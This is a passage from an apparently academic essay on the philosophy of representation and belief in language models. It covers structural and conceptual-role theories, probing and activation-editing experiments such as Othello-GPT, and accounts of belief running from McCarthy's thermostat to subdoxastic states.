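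Lässig says he measured ambiguity relative to a context, which included the kind of network and the kind of data. He suggests that a decoder trained on many different networks might learn to infer the context too. His own decoder identified with 99.8% accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothes. Inferring the context would reduce the number of candidates, but somebody would still have to label the networks used to train the new decoder.

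### Structures that the system exploits

Most defenders of structural theories agree that correspondence alone is not enough. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) draws on Nicholas Shea's work to explain the condition they usually add, which is that the system must exploit the correspondence. This requires that the system's later processing be sensitive to the relations between its states, and that its success depend on how well those relations match the relations in the world.

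Suppose the neurons in someone's brain vary in colour, and the colours happen to match something in the surroundings. The colours don't represent it, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Even if the brain does respond to the features that match, that isn't enough to make them represent what they match. The distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain may well respond to differences between those patterns, but they don't represent the asteroids, because the asteroids have nothing to do with whether the frog catches flies.

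Exploitation can also distinguish between the eight compasses. Suppose the four states control a robot that has to reach a charger. State A makes the robot drive north, so it reaches the charger only if A occurs when the charger is to the north. Only assignments on which A represents north explain the robot's success. Now suppose a second robot has the same circuits, but its wheels and sensors are mounted a quarter turn to the right. It succeeds when A occurs with the charger to the east. The two robots' internal states are identical but differ in content, so a theory that requires exploitation doesn't give us narrow content. On such a theory, structure determines what kind of content a system has, and the system's interactions with its surroundings determine which content of that kind it has.

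It is less clear what success depends on for a model that only reads and writes text than for one that drives. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. "Warsaw" is then a wrong answer if the model's task is to name capitals, but still a right one if its task is to predict the next word. To decide which task a model has, Williams looks at its training and concludes, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, that tuning on people's judgements can make truth part of the task. The objection about judges who share a false belief applies here too.

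Williams also warns that a model may use a different correspondence from the one researchers found. The model's colour terms might mirror patterns in how people use colour words, and those patterns might in turn mirror colours, so the match with colour would be a side effect. Abdou and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since simple word statistics scored almost as well as the language models.

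Even in a model trained only to predict text, one explanation can hold without the other. Suppose the text is by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the true capitals and adjust for the writer's mistakes, in which case it would exploit a correspondence with real geography to predict errors. Or it might rely on which names usually occur together. Williams suggests testing this on countries such as Australia and Nigeria, whose best-known city isn't the capital. Researchers could alter the activations to fit either the real capitals or the common word pairs, and see which change improves the model's predictions more. He concludes that text-only models might represent the real world, though experiments have yet to settle whether they do.

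Søgaard is more confident, citing several studies in which models performed better the more their structure resembled that of other languages or of databases of facts. But a model that has learned the statistics of words better would probably also resemble a database of facts more closely, so these studies don't distinguish between Williams's two explanations. Søgaard calls the reference he has in mind "weak" because it connects a model's states with other representations of the world, such as images, and not with the world itself.

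### A few anchors

Perhaps structure can determine what most of a system's internal states represent if causes fix what a few of them represent. Suppose someone has removed every name and the compass rose from the hiker's map, and she doesn't know its scale or whether it has been printed in reverse. If she recognises one village, she still doesn't know the map's orientation, its scale or whether it is reversed. Once she recognises two, only the map and its mirror image remain possible. A third village that isn't in line with the other two settles which is right, and with it the position of every other mark.

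In the compass example, making A north leaves two assignments, since east and west can still be swapped. Then making B east leaves only one. Making C south instead would have ruled out nothing, because C already has to be opposite A. How much an anchor rules out therefore depends on which symmetries remain.

This is roughly what happened in Patel and Pavlick's experiment. The examples of north and east were the anchors, and GPT-3 had to work out the rest of the compass from relations it had learned from text. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes also needed labelled places to turn the model's coordinates into latitude and longitude.

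The idea is attractive because it explains how people can think about so many things they have never encountered. But it means that configuration alone doesn't fix content, and the anchors face the same problems as causal theories. Something has to make a particular state about north rather than about the word "north". Patel and Pavlick's anchors don't help with this, because their grids were also text. The grids connected the word "north" with a 1 in the top row of a list of digits, which people know stands for a direction. The labels used to train a probe don't help either, because the model never receives them. For a model trained only on text, the anchors would have to be long causal chains like those that connect people's thoughts with enriched uranium.

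Søgaard also ends up with a mixed view. He thinks a model's internal structure is the natural way to fix concepts such as colours, and chains of communication are better suited to proper names. That division makes sense for the question about Toronto. The city's distances from other cities may distinguish it from Chicago, but it is hard to see how they could make a model's state be about Toronto instead of a city with the same surroundings on Twin Earth.

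### Piantadosi and Hill on conceptual role

Piantadosi and Hill reject the octopus argument's assumption that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. People understand "perpetual motion machine", though no such thing could exist, and they can think about an accordion the size of an aphid the first time they hear of one. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, yet people once used both names without knowing this.

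Piantadosi and Hill's main example is the postage stamp. A typical stamp is a small piece of printed paper, but a country could make stamps from glass, or make them larger than a house for very large parcels. Intelligent ants might use a smell as a stamp. Nobody who learns the word has considered all of these, but most people would recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill infer that the word's meaning comes from its role in a small theory. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards became a way to pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

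The same seems to hold in physics. Most people can say little about what forces and masses ultimately are, but they know that force equals mass times acceleration, and their thoughts about force still have meaning. On this view, a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered already has part of the concept of a stamp.

Text could teach a model such roles because people's concepts shape what they write. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the Moon. They say we can't determine what a model means from its architecture or training data, only from how its internal states relate to each other. They don't think current models fully capture any human concept, and they treat reference as one part of a conceptual role, with reference mattering for some words and not for others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)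 presents their view as one of three main replies to sceptics about meaning in language models. Another is the argument that models inherit reference from a community of speakers.

The stamp example shows that knowing what a word refers to is often a matter of knowing how it relates to other words. But the example relies on "pay", "letter" and "deliver" already having meanings. If those meanings come only from further words, Newman's problem applies to the whole web of words. For example, the equation f = ma has the same form as Ohm's law, in which voltage equals current times resistance, so a system that knew only the equation would have no more reason to be thinking about force than about voltage. Mass and acceleration could also change places, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. More physics would remove these particular ambiguities, but only by adding more terms whose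 meanings need fixing. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) makes the similar point that even a theory based on inference has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world.

Another difficulty is that no two thinkers make exactly the same inferences. If every connection counts, a stamp collector and a child have different concepts of a stamp, and a model's concepts change whenever its developers retrain it. It would then be hard to say that a model and its user disagree about where Toronto is, since they would be thinking about slightly different things. Piantadosi and Hill can reply that concepts overlap to varying degrees. They point out that people had a concept of water before they knew it was H₂O, and that the discovery enriched the concept without replacing it. But then we need to know which connections matter most, and we can't learn that from the web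 itself.

### What identical systems share

Lässig is interested in narrow content because of its possible role in consciousness. He draws on a view from Chalmers called narrow representationalism, which holds that a brain's internal states determine what it represents, and that what it represents determines what its owner experiences. On this view, a brain state that goes with seeing a red square could not equally well represent a green triangle, whatever was happening outside the brain. Because the view is controversial, Lässig makes his argument conditional on it, and he doesn't suggest that his digit networks are conscious.

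Narrow content by itself seems insufficient for beliefs about the world. The models on Earth and Twin Earth may share something like "the clear liquid that fills the lakes around here". We can't say whether this is true of the liquid in a glass until we know which planet "here" is on. In this respect narrow content resembles the word "here", which follows the same rule for everyone but refers to different places depending on where the speaker is.

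Even this description uses words such as "clear" and "lakes", and a purely internal theory has to explain their meaning too. If it explains them only by their place in a structure, then the content of the whole web of thoughts is only that some things exist and are related in some way that fits the pattern. Newman showed that this is true whenever enough things exist. A system whose thoughts about the compass had only this content would be right as long as the world contained four things of any kind, so it could hardly ever be mistaken.

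Chalmers notes that theories based on use, in which he includes conceptual role theories, often leave many such indeterminacies, while theories based on information do less well with abstract concepts such as democracy. Many philosophers therefore combine the two. In Chalmers's own theory, something like information fixes the content of perception, and inference fixes the content of thought. For a model trained only on text, the nearest thing to perception is receiving tokens. Its thoughts about Toronto would have to start from the word "Toronto" and refer to the city through something like "the place that people are writing about when they use this word".

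## Whether the system uses what the probe reads

Most defenders of structural theories require a system to exploit the match between its states and the world. A probe's accuracy can't show that the system does this, because researchers attach the probe from outside and its output doesn't go back into the model. Baker and colleagues give the example of the retina, whose signals carry information about which object a person is looking at. Her brain has to process those signals much further before it can act on that information. Other information may be easy to read but useless for the task, such as the texture of the walls for a rat looking for food in a maze. A state might also carry exactly the information an animal needs, in a convenient form, without affecting anything the animal does.

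### A probe that knows the rules

Goldstein and Levinstein use the board game Othello to explain the problem. Two players, one playing black and the other white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc.

A network might receive a list of moves, such as F5, D6, C3, and only preserve that list in its activations. A powerful enough probe could recover the list, learn the rules from its own training examples, and compute whether each square is black, white or empty. The probe would always be right about the board, even though nothing in the network represented it. Or the network might represent the board in one part of its activations, while the probe computed it from another part that the network ignores. The researchers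 would then have found the wrong state.

To rule out both possibilities, researchers change the part of the activation that the probe relies on and see whether the network's output changes as it should if that part carries the supposed content.

### Harding's three criteria

In 2023 the philosopher Harding proposed three criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares with his own:

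- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform a particular task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

The random networks whose activations reveal whether a film review is positive meet the first criterion, but nobody has reason to think they meet the second. Having some effect is not enough to meet it. Yetman remarks that he could use his map of Toronto to soak up spilled milk, but this would not be using what it shows about the streets. Similarly, if a state represents parts of speech, removing it should make a model worse at grammar, not just worse at telling dogs from horses.

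Yetman leaves out the misrepresentation criterion, and Herrmann and Levinstein call it redundant for their purposes. Harding includes it because correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that a driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that is wrong about all the other streets. He adds that knowledge can't be false, yet it would be odd to deny that it represents anything.

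These examples show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but not that something can represent without being able to misrepresent. The highway map misrepresents the side streets. Someone who knows that Toronto is in Canada is in a state that would be false if the border had moved last night. Yetman can do without the criterion because he only wants conditions that are jointly sufficient for representation, and he leaves aside belief, which has to allow for mistakes.

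### Othello-GPT

In the Othello experiment, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022, *Emergent World Representations*) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs when the game starts. The input included no description of the board or the rules, and no information that C3 is next to C4. After training, the model's top-ranked next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

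The model had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. On ordinary games, including those that began with C5, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes to read from an activation whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained copy of the network. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but about 26% of the time on the untrained copy. An untrained network also preserves some information about the moves, and the same kind of probe couldn't work out the board from that. This makes it less likely that the probe on the trained network was computing the board itself from the moves. But training might have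 made the list of moves easier to read without leading the model to represent the board.

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. They chose one square, wrote down the board B′ that would result from changing it, and repeatedly adjusted the activation x:

x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′) / ∂x.

Here p(x) is the board that the probe reads from x, L measures how far that board is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The probe's weights stay fixed, and the activation changes until the probe reads the new board from it. Li and colleagues edited the activations at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board from the earlier moves.

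Changing a square changes which moves are legal. For an edited board with five legal moves, for example, Li and colleagues took the model's top five predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. They tested 1,000 edited boards that legal play could have produced. Measured against the edited board, the model's predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

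They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game could have produced, and the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards are especially good evidence against the clever probe. If the activations held only a list of moves, an edit could at most turn it into another list, and no list of legal moves leads to one of these boards. The model still predicted the right moves for them.

The linear probes had failed because Li and colleagues labelled the discs black or white. Yetman describes a follow-up with the same model, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), in which Nanda and colleagues labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move. Linear probes then worked well. A disc's colour depends on both whose it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't combine two facts in that way. Nanda and colleagues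 could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activation at each layer, and the predicted moves changed to fit. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the study to seven language models and matched their internal states with the board with up to 99% accuracy, using an unsupervised method.

However, the model doesn't rely on the board throughout the game. Towards the end, almost every empty square is a legal move, and Nanda and colleagues found that the model often computes its next move before it computes the board. A probe on a later layer may still read the board correctly, but that board state comes too late to affect the choice of move.

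### Rules of thumb and new tasks

Goldstein and Levinstein mention later evidence that Othello-GPT also predicts moves with a collection of rules of thumb. One such rule might link a recent move directly to a likely next one, without using the board. Since the edits did change the predictions, the model must use the board as well as these rules.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello also rely on the board in new tasks. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on a small number of labelled games. Different games can lead to the same position, so a model that relies on the position should give all of these games the same label, including games whose labels it has never seen. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 on a measure of this tendency, while the same kind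 of network without Othello training scored 0.71.

The trained models did pick up on which moves were legal. They were more likely to give two different positions the same label if those positions allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model to write out the whole board. Even when the model got the board wrong, the legal moves on the board it wrote were often the same as those on the actual board.

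This is consistent with the editing experiments, because Li and colleagues scored the model only on legal moves, and a state that captured just enough of the board to determine those moves would have done equally well. But it bears on a disagreement between Harding and Yetman. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, so a state may represent something for one task and not for another. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, so he relates representation to a wider range of behaviour. Vafa and colleagues found something in the transformer more like directions for a single journey, which favours Harding's caution in tying representation to a task. Their evidence about the original task is indirect, though, because further training changes a model's weights. A model might use the board to predict moves and still not draw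 on it when it learns something new.

### Orbits without forces

Vafa and colleagues' main example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

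They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, using 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, and its answers for the rest were poor. In a larger test, they trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When the program searched the answers of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time.

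Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of this failure to how the transformer received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, added noise to make the model's predictions more stable, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

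In the model given only two past positions, linear probes accounted for about 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's shape and orientation. In the model given 100 positions, the figures were about 90% for the force and 99.8% for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first model computes forces, as Newton did, and that the second fits an ellipse to the past orbit and continues it, as Kepler might have done. The second model also made better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

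If they are right, a probe can read the force fairly well from a model that doesn't use forces to predict orbits. This isn't surprising, because the force in these simulations follows from the planet's position, which is part of the model's input. But it weakens their conclusion, because their evidence for the two methods also comes from probes. Researchers could test that conclusion by changing the represented force in one model and the represented ellipse in the other, and checking whether the predicted orbits change to match.

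### Reading along one direction and steering along another

To edit an activation, researchers must choose a direction to move it in, and they often reuse the probe's direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined whether the direction that best detects a property also best changes the model's behaviour. They used three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and two properties, whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive.

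A small example shows why the two directions can differ. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and both are on average 1 higher for true sentences than for false ones. The mean difference is therefore (1, 1). Suppose also that among true sentences, and also among false ones, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second has a variance of 1. A probe should then give more weight to the second number, because it varies less. If the two numbers vary independently, the best weights are inversely proportional to their variances, 1/9 to 1, which gives the direction (1, 9).

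The direction (1, 9) is a better probe than (1, 1) because it puts the average scores of true and false sentences 1.05 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.63. But adding (1, 9) to an activation hardly changes the first number, so if the rest of the network relies on both numbers, this makes only one of the two changes needed. A probe may also give weight to a number whose average is the same for true and false sentences, if subtracting it cancels noise in another number. Changing that number would change the probe's reading without making the activation any more like that of a true sentence.

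Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole series of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how activations vary among sentences of the same kind, I is the identity matrix, and λ determines how much this variation counts. With a very large λ, w points along the mean difference, and with a smaller λ it moves closer to the best probe's direction. The researchers compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction would appear more effective just because it was applied more strongly.

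At the layer the researchers had chosen in advance, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in any of the six combinations of model and property. They repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, and in 59 of the resulting 60 combinations, the best steering directions lay at least as close to the mean difference as the best probing directions did. For positive reviews, a direction in between steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when they used the same texts for probing and steering. They calculated their directions from formulas, so the exact results may not carry over to probes trained step by step.

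A failed intervention along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the property, because another direction might have worked. Yetman points out that a network may also have two states that each suffice for an answer, so that editing either one alone would make no difference. Similarly, if lightning and a kitchen fire would each have been enough to burn down a house, preventing just one of them wouldn't have saved it. Researchers can check for such states by rerunning the model on the same input and editing different states each time.

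### When any network matches any algorithm

Successful interventions can mislead too. Researchers sometimes use causal abstraction to try to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, and not just that it uses a particular state. They match the algorithm's steps with parts of the network and test the match by intervention. For example, the text "Ann and Bob found a key. Bob gave it to" should continue with "Ann". A simple algorithm would record whether the giver was named first or second, then output the other name.

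To test for this algorithm, researchers look for a map that rearranges the activation so that one part of the result records the giver's place. They then run the network on a version of the input in which Ann gives the key away, copy that part of the result, and insert it into the original run. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change from "Ann" to "Bob".

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any one-to-one map, however complicated, then any network that performs a task matches any algorithm for that task, under fairly weak assumptions. The test then can't show which algorithm the network uses. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that different inputs produce different activations at every layer. Every possible output must also be reachable from some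 activation at each layer, and the network must have enough parts, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. The map can therefore recover the input, carry out the algorithm's steps itself, and pick an activation that makes the network give the required answer. This is like the probe that works out the Othello board itself, except that the map also controls the network's output.

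The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. So Sutter and colleagues trained maps on real language models, using sentences much like the one about Ann and Bob. With a complicated enough map, the swaps had the predicted effect 100% of the time, even in models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to this only once a model was fully trained and could do the task. Requiring simple maps therefore makes the test meaningful again, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how simple the maps must be, since networks may store some information in complicated ways.

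The Othello edits hold up fairly well against this result. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the network's answers match the algorithm's. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board, so the moves the model predicted after an edit were a real test of whether it used what the probe read. Nanda and colleagues also got the same effect with linear edits, which leave much less room for the editing method itself to produce the effect.

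### Several contents for one use

A successful intervention along a simple direction shows that the state affects what the model does in a way that fits the supposed content. This also rules out some things that the state tracks but doesn't represent. Yetman's map carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but nothing he does on his way through Toronto depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink.

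However, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, changing an internal state doesn't establish what that state represents. Li and colleagues described their edits as turning a disc from white to black, but any other content that predicts the same changes in the model's moves fits the experiment equally well. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest one alternative, which is that the state for a square may represent only whatever about that square affects which moves are legal, rather than the colour of its disc.

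Reflecting the board in the diagonal from A1 to H8 swaps C4 with D3, leaves the starting position unchanged, and turns every legal game into another legal game. We could therefore also say that the state Li and colleagues took to represent C4 really represents D3, as long as we reinterpret all the other states and all the moves in the same way. Every edit would have the predicted effect under either description.

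The same problem arises for truth. Suppose researchers edit the state that marks "Toronto is in Canada" as true, and the model then answers "no" when asked whether Toronto is in Canada. This would show that the model uses the state to answer. But if the model's answers follow what people generally accept, editing a state that represents general acceptance would have the same effect.

In this case, researchers could edit the state for "Bats are blind" and then ask the model both whether bats are blind and whether most people think so. The edit should mainly affect the answer about bats if the state represents truth, but it should affect both answers if the state represents general acceptance. By contrast, no further test on lists of moves could distinguish C4 from D3, because everything Othello-GPT does fits both. The token stands for C4 because people who read it put the disc on C4.

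## What turns a representation into a belief

Even if a state in a model represents that Toronto is in Canada, and the model uses that state, the model may not believe that Toronto is in Canada, because a system can represent something without taking it to be true. Chalmers gives the example of someone who supposes that it is raining in order to conclude that if it is raining, the match will be cancelled. Her supposition has the same content as the belief that it is raining, and she reasons with it in much the same way. But she doesn't reach for an umbrella, and she drops the supposition once she has her conclusion. Desires can have this content too. A farmer who wants it to rain may pay a pilot to seed the clouds, which he would have no reason to do if he believed that it was already raining.

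Philosophers who think of beliefs as representations in the head hold that a representation must play a certain role there to be a belief. They sometimes describe such a representation as being in the "belief box", although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they don't mean a literal box. The phrase only names the role, so we still need to know what the role is.

Beliefs also usually last. People believe that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. Chalmers locates lasting beliefs in a neural network's weights and active judgements in its activations. On this view, a probe that reads a single activation could detect at most a judgement the model is making at that moment.

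### What a character believes

Psychologists test children's understanding of belief with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues gave similar stories to two small language models in 2024 and could use linear probes to read separately what the main character believed and what was true.

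Models seem to work out what a character believes when asked, rather than keep a finished list of each character's beliefs. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. They found that the model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model uses the marks for Carla and the cup to find the drink. To test this, they replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" with those from a version of the story in which Carla's sentence came first. "Beer" now had the mark of the second drink, which matched Carla and her cup, and the model tended to answer "beer".

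Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models separate belief from reality. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A good model completes "Anna thinks the cup is" with "blue" and "In fact the cup is" with "red". It might do this by storing "blue" with a label that marks it as Anna's belief.

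The researchers searched for a small part of the activation that controls the answer about Anna. When they copied this part from a run in which Anna believed the cup was green, the model answered "green". They then made the same swap while asking about reality. Across three models, the part found for belief changed the answers about reality 87% to 95% as effectively, and the part found for reality also changed the answers about belief. This part of the activation therefore seems to hold a colour without marking it as believed or real.

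A different part of the activation, over the last word of the question, selects which colour the model gives. With the neutral prompt "The cup is", the models usually gave the real colour. Steele and colleagues then inserted the same part of the activation from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour. The models always switched to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, not the colour from the other text. When the researchers removed this part from the model OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on questions about belief fell from 96% to zero, while removing a random part of the same size made almost no difference.

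So a state can carry content without carrying an attitude, and we may need to look elsewhere in the system to learn how it treats that content. A probe could easily mislead us about this. In one of the models, a probe on the activation over the colour word distinguished perfectly between colours from the sentence about belief and colours from the one about reality. Someone with only this result might conclude that the model stores each colour as "believed" or "real", although the part that controls the answer works the same way for both. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that the same arrangement handles fictional and counterfactual contexts, so models may also use it to track suppositions.

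Some of the mechanisms aren't specific to belief. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In one photograph story, a photographer takes a picture of a food truck on Elm Avenue, the owner then drives the truck to Juniper Lane, and the question is where the photograph shows the truck. They also used short computer programs in which a variable either kept an old value or changed along with another variable.

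In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, responded to the difference between outdated and current information in all three tasks. Sahin and colleagues calculated how these heads' outputs changed when a photograph was out of date, then added that change while the model read a story about belief. This shifted the model's answer slightly more than adding the corresponding change from the belief stories did. Photographs don't have beliefs, so these heads seem to track whether a record still matches the world. The researchers allow that the model may have other mechanisms specific to belief.

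These experiments concern attitudes that a model ascribes to others. Even "In reality the cup is red" is a line in a story, so a model can answer "red" without believing the cup exists. To find the model's own beliefs, we would need to know what it means for the model itself to rely on something as true.

### McCarthy's thermostat

Perhaps a state is a belief if it responds to how things are and guides the system towards a goal. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argues, "partly as a provocation", that even a thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the chosen temperature and off when it is a degree warmer. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or just right, and the goal of keeping the room just right. He ascribes no beliefs to it about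 whether the heating is on or about its own beliefs.

McCarthy considers it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he asked whether the thermostat there mistakenly believed that it was too cold, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither thermostat was mistaken, because the fault was a stuck valve. McCarthy admits that we can understand a thermostat without mentioning beliefs. But the same beliefs fit thermostats that measure temperature in different ways, so they describe something these thermostats have in common.

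McCarthy also lists criteria for ascribing a set of beliefs to a machine. The set should include obvious consequences of some of its members, change sensibly with new observations, and be as consistent as possible. It should also help explain the machine's behaviour as an attempt to reach its goals. Finally, it should contain as few beliefs as possible, so that we don't ascribe any to stones. The thermostat's beliefs are consistent and lead to suitable action, but McCarthy concedes that the thermostat does no reasoning and need not understand the concept "too cold".

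It is also unclear why we should call the thermostat's state a belief. The same state indicates that the room is too cold and turns on the heating, so it could as easily be a desire for heat. McCarthy mentions a more complex description that separates these two roles, with one belief about the actual temperature and another about what it should be. The effect of a temperature reading then depends on the goal. If the room is at 20 degrees, the heating stays off with the dial at 18 but comes on with the dial at 22.

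A first requirement, then, is that a belief that p should combine with the system's goals to guide action. The system should tend to do what would achieve those goals if p were true. This explains why the two farmers act differently, and why someone who merely supposes that it is raining doesn't take an umbrella.

One objection is that many beliefs never guide any action. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an American who never travels but believes there is a church in Nice. We can answer that this belief would guide her if she needed a church there. McCarthy similarly says that a thermostat with severed wires still knows whether the room is too cold. The greater problem is that a thermostat with a dial meets the requirement, and most people would deny that it believes anything.

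### States cut off from inference

Some cells in the visual cortex fire when there is an edge at a particular angle in a particular part of the visual field. They help a person see a table and put her cup on it. But she doesn't believe there is an edge at 40 degrees in the upper left of her visual field, and has probably never thought about it.

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) uses "subdoxastic" for states that help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves. He argues that beliefs differ from these states because we have conscious access to our beliefs and because our beliefs are integrated with each other in inference.

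Linguists who follow Noam Chomsky, for example, think that speakers represent elaborate grammatical rules they have never heard of. An English speaker who hears "He said that Tom was late" knows at once that "he" isn't Tom, perhaps because she represents a rule that excludes this reading. Suppose she is also a linguist, and believes that if English has this rule, a colleague's theory is wrong. She relies on the rule whenever she speaks, but this doesn't lead her to conclude that the theory is wrong, and she might even deny that the rule exists.

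A second requirement is that the system be able to combine a belief with its other beliefs, whatever they are about, and draw conclusions from them together. This excludes the edge-detecting cells, the rule of grammar and the thermostat.

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a later text with the same title as Stich's, describes a possible counterexample to this requirement. Someone is ready to judge consciously that a grammatical principle holds. She also believes that if it holds, Chomsky is mistaken, yet she has no tendency to infer that he is. It seems natural to say that she believes the principle but reasons badly.

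Capgras delusion is a real case of poor integration. People with it are often convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't fit this into a wider account of who did it and why. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) cites a suggestion that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. If so, how much a state counts as a belief may depend on how well it is integrated.

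Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited the weights of the language model GPT-J so that it would complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome" instead of "Paris". The change affected more than that sentence, since the edited model also gave advice such as flying to Rome to see the tower. But it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "Eiffel Tower", even though that follows just as directly.

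Suppositions can meet this requirement too. The person who supposed that it was raining combined this with what she knew about the match, so availability to inference doesn't distinguish supposing from believing.

### Evidence

According to a third requirement, a belief that p should tend to arise when the system has good evidence for p and disappear when it gets good evidence against p, whatever form the evidence takes. This distinguishes belief from supposition, which need not respond to evidence. Someone looking at a blue sky can suppose that it is raining, but she would find it very hard to believe it.

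Beliefs can change in response to many kinds of evidence, while thermostats and edge-detecting cells respond to only one. A thermostat in direct sunlight, for example, can't correct its reading for the sun's heat. Perception can be limited in a similar way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads at its ends and the other has inverted arrowheads. Measuring the lines corrects our belief about their length, but they still look unequal.

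Not all beliefs respond well to evidence. Shevlin contrasts people's beliefs about where they left their glasses, which they acquire and discard easily, with religious and political views, which are often tied to emotion and social identity. If beliefs had to respond quickly to evidence, many strong convictions would not count as beliefs.

People can also say one thing and act as though they believed another. A visitor on a glass floor above a canyon may sincerely say that it will hold her and still be unable to take a step. We might conclude that she believes it will hold, because that belief responds to evidence and her fear doesn't. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* discusses arguments of this kind by the philosopher Tamar Gendler and by Stich. It replies that the states behind what people say are less sophisticated than they seem, and the states behind their other behaviour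 are more sophisticated than they seem, so both could count as beliefs.

### The generality constraint

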